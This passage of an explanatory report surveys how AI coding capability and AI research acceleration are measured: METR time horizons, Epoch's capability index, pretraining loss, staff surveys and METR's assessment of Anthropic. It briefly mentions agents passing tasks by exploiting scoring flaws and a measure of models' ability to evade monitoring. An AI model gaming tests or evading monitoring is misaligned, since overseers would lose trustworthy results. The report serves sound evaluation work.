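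Two other results are consistent with the idea that much of the models' judgement comes from training. In Kanke's study, a fresh copy of each model, given only the paper and the proposed experiments, predicted the outcomes about as accurately as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 benefited less from its history than the weaker Sonnet 4.6 did, perhaps because it already knew more of the lessons.

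But public code is a biased record of experience. It preserves finished programs and accepted changes much better than abandoned designs or the conversations in which teams rejected them. A model may therefore repeat engineers' advice not to overwrite account balances but fail to recognize when an exception is safe. The failures in *MemDev-Bench* suggest that even agents with directly relevant notes often don't check whether the notes still apply.

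For a forecaster, advice that a model learned from reading is as useful as advice from experience, as long as the new project resembles published ones. To test whether an agent also learns from experience, as the third level requires, researchers could give it several billing projects in a row. Suppose it discovers on the first that dentists in one group of clinics share a bank account, so the standard way of matching payments to dentists fails. On the next project, it should ask about shared accounts before it designs anything, and use the standard method if there are none. Researchers could compare it with a copy that lacks the first project's records to see how much of this behaviour came from experience. None of the experiments described here made that comparison across whole software projects.

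## Measuring capability by task length and by combined scores

Coding benchmarks go out of date quickly. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified less than two years after publishing it, and nobody can convert those scores into FrontierCode scores. Forecasters who follow progress over many years need measures that stay useful as models improve. The best known is METR's time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability in human working time. Other measures combine the results of many benchmarks or test how well a model predicts text.

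### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure in which skilled professionals first do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three engineers fix a fault in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When nobody has succeeded, staff estimate the time.

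The agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. For a task of length t, the predicted chance is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

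The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, because some tasks closely resemble each other. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To find the 80% time horizon, METR solves the same formula for p = 0.8, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

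Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Another agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5 would reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less, but its predicted success rate would still be 20% on 64-hour tasks. The two agents look identical on a chart of 50% horizons, but a firm that needs dependable work would much prefer the one with the steeper slope.

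### What the hours mean

The hours describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The hours are also those of people who are new to the program. The people who do METR's tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task with little context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. For instance, an engineer who has worked at the dental firm for years might add the export button in half an hour, while a capable contractor needs four hours, mostly to read the code. By METR's method this is a four-hour task, but an agent that can do it saves the firm only half an hour of its own engineer's time.

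The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and even worse when people judged the whole result, as in its reviews of agents' patches. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

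As on the longest tasks, a 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why 1,000 short problems do not make a long task

METR requires each task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

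This rule affects how forecasters should read the time horizon for whole projects. Suppose the dental firm needs to convert 1,000 old report templates to a new format, and each takes a person an hour. The job would take one person half a year, but an agent with a time horizon of a few hours could do most of it, and checks would find many of the failures. The billing system might take as many hours, but its parts depend on each other, so it is much closer to a single long task.

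Most projects fall between these cases. In the Bun port, the first translation split easily into 1,448 files, while the repairs that followed depended more on each other. The port's length in METR's sense is therefore much less than the three engineer-years Sumner estimated, but nobody has worked out how much less.

Newman and Cotra disagree partly about this number. When Newman converted 100 person-years into 200,000 hours, he treated the whole project as one task, whereas Cotra thinks a horizon of weeks might be enough. A measured horizon is the length of task an agent can manage, so it cannot settle how long the tasks within the project are.

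### From the first chart to the 16-hour limit

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Their chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

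Changing the tasks altered the apparent speed of progress. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, to 3.5 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days, partly because METR had no new estimates for the earliest models and used the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

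The larger suite soon became too easy as well. In March 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that Planned Obsolescence gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the method needs failed tasks to estimate where an agent's ability ends, and an agent that solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite leaves few failures. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy" and warned readers not to rely on the exact figure.

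In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so METR could hardly have used them to distinguish a stronger model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon.

### How modelling choices change the result

With so few hard tasks, the published number depends heavily on how analysts fit the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting procedure, which had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. It then tested other reasonable choices, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6:

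| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

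Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. If METR assumes that it passed them all, the model's 50% horizon falls by a quarter, even though its record improves. This happens because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

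Errors in the human times also tend to raise the result. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam partly reflect luck. The adjustment in the table is uncertain because METR made it by adding artificial errors to the data, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data without errors.

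The drop on private tasks came mostly from RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

All the figures in the table lie inside the confidence interval or at its edge, so the choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task were half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

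Errors that differ between short and long tasks could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had done the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as those that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth from GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, was in the easier range below 30 minutes.

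### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new results for public models and focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task suite includes some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended.

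The horizon has continued to grow on tasks that a computer can score. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, much longer than the longest task in the previous suite.

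But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. METR found in an earlier analysis that such estimates contain larger errors than measured times, and that errors tend to make the longest tasks seem longer than they are. If the same holds for the new suite, a horizon estimated at a working week could really be much shorter. Better data would be expensive, since several experts would each have to spend a week or more on every task, and the usual average excludes the times of those who fail.

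METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful as additions to their own work. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models did improve at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This bar is evidently lower than METR's standard for adopting an evaluation. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and with few tasks of this kind, one unusual task can change the overall result. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends in work that is hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

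The results seem to conflict with *TasteVal*, on which Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at choosing experiments. But *TasteVal* shows the model a score after each experiment, while in METR's task the model has to decide for itself what makes an evaluation good.

### Time horizons on work inside AI companies

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did less well on real tasks from its own employees than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the gap by comparing 80% horizons on internal work, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google DeepMind. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes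 at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google DeepMind, which would put the implied horizons at roughly nine hours and six hours.

The gap is far larger than the factor of two or three that Greenblatt estimated for typical internal tasks. Differences between the two comparisons could explain some of the discrepancy. Greenblatt estimated the 50% horizon, whereas Naam used the 80% horizon, which depends strongly on the slope of the curve. In the worked example above, halving the slope cut the 80% horizon from an hour to 15 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at four hours. Real work is probably more varied than METR's tasks, which would flatten the curve. Naam's comparison figures also come from converting the models' scores on a general index of ability into time horizons, which adds uncertainty that using METR's own measurements of these models would have avoided.

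For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing may matter more than its size. If ability on real work always lagged behind ability on METR's tasks by the same factor, it would follow the same trend after a fixed delay. But Naam calculates that the gap roughly tripled between June and October 2026. If it kept widening, ability on real work would grow more slowly than METR's chart suggests. Four months of data from two companies are too little to show whether the gap will keep widening.

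### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam boards use this method to compare students who took different papers. It gives each model a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

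score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. METR bases the difficulty of a task on the time people need to complete it, but Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from how well models do on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known results as closely as possible.

Suppose one model has a capability of 174 and another has 169. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 92% and 87%, which are close enough for chance or a few flawed questions to hide the difference. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, it predicts 60% and 48%. Models don't all have to take every test, as long as enough benchmarks share some models to connect the scale. Epoch AI can therefore extend the index by adding harder benchmarks as models approach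 the maximum score on the old ones. METR has to find or estimate human times for new tasks before it can extend its measure.

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within a week. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change to the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets readers compare two models directly. Previously, readers had less basis for judging whether a small lead was real.

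Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a METR investigation that found the AECI rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. Comparing these rates assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. METR had other evidence of the acceleration, but the published report redacts most of the evidence its writers found most informative.

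A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is a small sample of one organisation's work, but the result resembles what OpenAI found with its own staff. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to put into a benchmark, and averaging many of them keeps that bias.

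The ECI and the time horizon may share other errors. Progress appears to have sped up in 2024 on both measures, but the forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the same artefact could have produced both accelerations, because benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure. For example, if test builders pick tasks just beyond the reach of current models and companies then train for those kinds of task, scores will rise quickly on any measure built from those tasks.

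### Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, rather than how well it performs tasks. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69; at 60%, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

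In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the typical probability of the correct token rises by about 17%, compared with 2% for a fall of 0.022.

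Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained informative while many tests became obsolete, and that falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss is a continuous measure, so models can't exhaust it by passing every task, as they can with a pass-or-fail test. It does have a floor, because some text is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is.

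Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but still scores well below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

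Kaplan also warns that a company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give a correct token a probability of zero. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious but worry about subtler versions. Even without cheating, only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared, not the figures themselves, because each company tests on its own code and may split text into tokens differently.

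His last objection is that if companies agreed to cap pretraining loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic therefore wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues accept that a cap on loss would be incomplete but still favour one as part of a wider agreement.

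The recent acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. He reads the curve as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages of training after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

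### Which levels these measures can detect

By Mowshowitz's reading, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period coding agents went from struggling with small fixes to passing most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and METR's time-horizon estimates rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who watched only loss would have almost completely missed the arrival of the single-feature level. The time horizon captured it much better, because many of METR's tasks are about the size of a feature. But those tasks are self-contained, and the automatic scoring checks only whether a change works, so the time horizon doesn't measure whether the change fits an old program with unwritten rules.

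The time horizon covers only the beginning of the whole-project level. The longest tasks that agents now complete take a person about a week, while the dental firm's billing system would take months. During a long task, an agent has to work with the results of its early decisions, but METR discards the code when the task ends and starts the next task from a fresh program. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon even if its designs become impossible to change after three months.

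The skills the ECI measures depend on which benchmarks it includes. If Epoch AI included a benchmark of multi-step projects, progress at the second level would raise the score, but so would progress in mathematics. Two models could both score 174 even if one excelled at mathematics but could not maintain a program, while the other was competent at software engineering but unable to prove theorems. A forecaster would need the separate benchmark results to determine either model's coding level.

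None of these measures tests judgement carried from one project to another. Loss may reflect some of the judgement that models learn from training data, since a model that predicts unfamiliar code well has probably learned a lot about how engineers build programs. But loss does not measure whether an agent uses that knowledge to reject a bad design. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing judgement, though the agent starts it without experience from earlier projects.

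METR could adapt the time horizon to measure how much an agent gains from experience. At present each attempt is independent, and both people and agents start with little context so that the comparison is fair. Researchers could instead give an agent a series of related projects, let it keep its notes, and compare its horizon on the later projects with that of a copy that does them without the notes. If the first agent's horizon were eight hours and the copy's were four, experience would have doubled the length of task the agent could manage.

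## Levels defined by replacing engineers or speeding up AI research

Some capability scales define levels by an AI's effect on an AI company instead of by its skills. The criterion is whether the company could manage without its human engineers, or how much faster the AI makes its research. Coding ability, memory and judgement count only as far as they change that result. Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress often use these levels, because AI that speeds up AI research would make its successors arrive sooner.

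### From superhuman coder to top-expert-dominating AI

The best-known milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The first is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that lets an AI company run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any researcher's area of expertise. A company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

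The tasks include setting up experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

The group's later forecasts use a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition sets no fixed multiples for the agents' speed or number. It also compares two losses to the whole company, whereas the older definition compared each agent with the best engineer.

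Suppose a company's engineers and its AI together complete 400 tasks a month. The engineers alone would complete 100 and the AI alone 90, so if the company had to give up one, it would keep the engineers. If a better model could complete 110 alone, the company would have an Automated Coder, even though it would still lose most of its output without the engineers. Human engineers can therefore still be useful at this level, and an AI system could reach it without being 30 times as fast as anyone.

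The superhuman AI researcher extends the standard from coding to all the cognitive work of AI research, including choosing experiments. Such a system could fully automate AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it also has to match the best lawyers and historians.

### Greenblatt's levels of research labour acceleration

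In late 2024, Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposed levels based on how much AI speeds up research labour, without using job titles. AI accelerates this labour fivefold if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work five times faster would. The baseline is a company with only the AI that was public in January 2023. The company may spend up to as much on running AI assistants as it does on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt its work to them. Greenblatt excludes hardware research.

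He sketched what each level might look like and marked several of the numbers as rough guesses:

| Level | How capable the AI seems | Length of task it can handle | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Like a weak junior engineer, but fast, persistent and very knowledgeable, with some stupid mistakes | 4 hours | About 1.6x |
| 10x | Like a median engineer at a top AI company, but somewhat less robust | 2 days | About 3.2x |
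| TEDAI (his spelling) | Like a top human expert, with further advantages that let it dominate | Over a year | Very unclear, perhaps 15x |
| Very generally superhuman | Far better than people at virtually everything | No estimate | No estimate |

His TEDAI must also work at least twice as fast as top experts and cost no more than five times as much. He later wished he had included full automation of AI research as a separate level, probably below TEDAI.

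The last column grows more slowly than the first because research labour is only one source of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and companies improve their models partly by training them with more of it. Greenblatt assumed that two-fifths of progress came from better software and three-fifths from other sources. If L is the acceleration of labour and b is the share of the added speed lost to waiting for computing power, his formula is

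overall progress = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1)(1 − b))

With b at 25%, speeding up labour 5x makes progress only 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt also considered using the square root of L as the speed of software progress, which reduces the result to about 1.5 times.

One reader objected that, by the original wording, an old model such as GPT-4.1 might already have counted as a large acceleration of labour. Companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AI models generate or grade, and without those models they might have had no workable method at all. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader then pointed out the opposite risk, that an AI system mediocre at employees' usual work could still be so good at mass-producing training tasks that progress accelerated sharply.

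### Coding uplift, research labour and overall progress

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Research labour acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up all the work of the people who improve the models. Overall progress is how fast the models improve.

Suppose researchers at an AI company spend 60% of their time on coding and 40% on choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to each other. AI makes the coding six times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 10 hours of coding and 40 hours of everything else, so research labour is twice as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, with a quarter of the added speed lost, overall progress becomes 1.3 times as fast. The company could truthfully report a speedup of 6x, 2x or 1.3x, depending on whether it measures coding, research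 labour or overall progress.

Forecasters also need to know the baseline for a multiplier. Greenblatt compares a company with one that has only the AI of January 2023, while most surveys ask people to imagine working without AI. Measures of overall progress usually compare the current pace with the pace in an earlier period, when researchers may already have had some help from AI.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

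AI companies use similar levels to decide when a model requires stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly result from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

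The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, against a 2024 baseline, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

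These thresholds are based on three different quantities. OpenAI's "High" level is about research labour, Anthropic's threshold is about overall progress, and Google DeepMind's second threshold is about replacing people. A company could meet one of these thresholds and still be well short of another.

### Randomized trials of developers

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up coding is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR did this with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

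That result is out of date because the tools have changed a lot. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted over 800 tasks from 143 repositories. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, an uplift of about 1.2x, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

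METR considers these figures too low, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

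Agents have also made time harder to record. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear which hours to count. Others said that the quality of their finished work, such as how much testing or documentation it included, depended on whether they could use AI. Completion times don't measure such differences. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that randomize by developer. Randomizing by developer would stop participants from choosing which tasks to hold back, but even more developers might refuse to join.

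Better trials would still measure only the first of the three quantities. Knowing that a developer fixes bugs in an open-source library twice as fast is not enough to estimate how much faster an AI company could find a better way to train models.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys are cheap, and companies can run them where they would not allow a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x.

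Speedup can exceed the gain in value when people switch to tasks that AI has made much faster. Suppose an engineer used to run four experiments in a 40-hour week, at ten hours each. With AI, an experiment takes five hours, and a data dashboard takes one hour instead of 20. The engineer now runs six experiments and builds ten dashboards a week. This work would have taken 260 hours by hand, so the engineer could report a speedup of 6.5x. But if the dashboards hardly matter, the week's work is only about 1.5 times as valuable as before. METR suspects that answers to Anthropic's staff surveys contain this error.

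Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of METR's questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample could also overrepresent enthusiasts.

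Anthropic's surveys have produced quickly rising figures. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users at the company reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to *wunan's shortform*. The gap suggests that a few very high answers pulled up the mean. Anthropic's figure for April 2026 was about 4x, and in October staff put it at about 12x. The rise probably reflects some real change, but the figures don't form a consistent series. METR counted fewer than 20 respondents in each of the surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the October figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

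A small survey can also mislead a company that wants to rule out a level. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found little evidence in it about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead, since they are used to judging whether spending on AI pays off.

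METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and employers receive most of the benefit. It suggests taking the tools away from some participants and also asking employers the question. That would come close to testing half of the Automated Coder definition, which is what a company would lose without AI. It is much harder to test the other half, which is what the company would lose without its engineers.

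### Merged code and the share of work done by AI

Companies can also count what their engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now merge about eight times as much code per person as before, but warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. When code is easier to produce, people write more of it for minor purposes, and the extra lines may be less useful than the earlier ones. A METR note on Anthropic, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, estimates an uplift far smaller than eightfold.

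The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, and later called the prediction "absolutely true" of his company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that claim probably false in the straightforward sense. Even if it were true, it would be little evidence of how much faster engineers work. If writing code took 30% of their time and AI now wrote nine-tenths of it instantly, they would work only about 1.4 times as fast, and the gain would be smaller if they had to correct the code. Redwood Research still considers versions of the measure worth tracking, because they are easier to observe than the total speedup and have some predictive value.

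Since September 2026, Anthropic has also reported what share of its research AI does. This measure comes closer to what the higher milestones describe, because it includes more than code. But it has the same weakness, because AI's share would rise if people gave it many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, even if the important decisions took researchers as long as ever. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has extrapolated the company's data to the point where Claude leads Anthropic's research. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

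### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of these effects at any AI company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

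Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and headcount, and its own analyses of how much AI was helping. It also disclosed when each model became available to most employees, so METR could include models that the public had never seen and date them from when they could start to affect research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

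Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the actual figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

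The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

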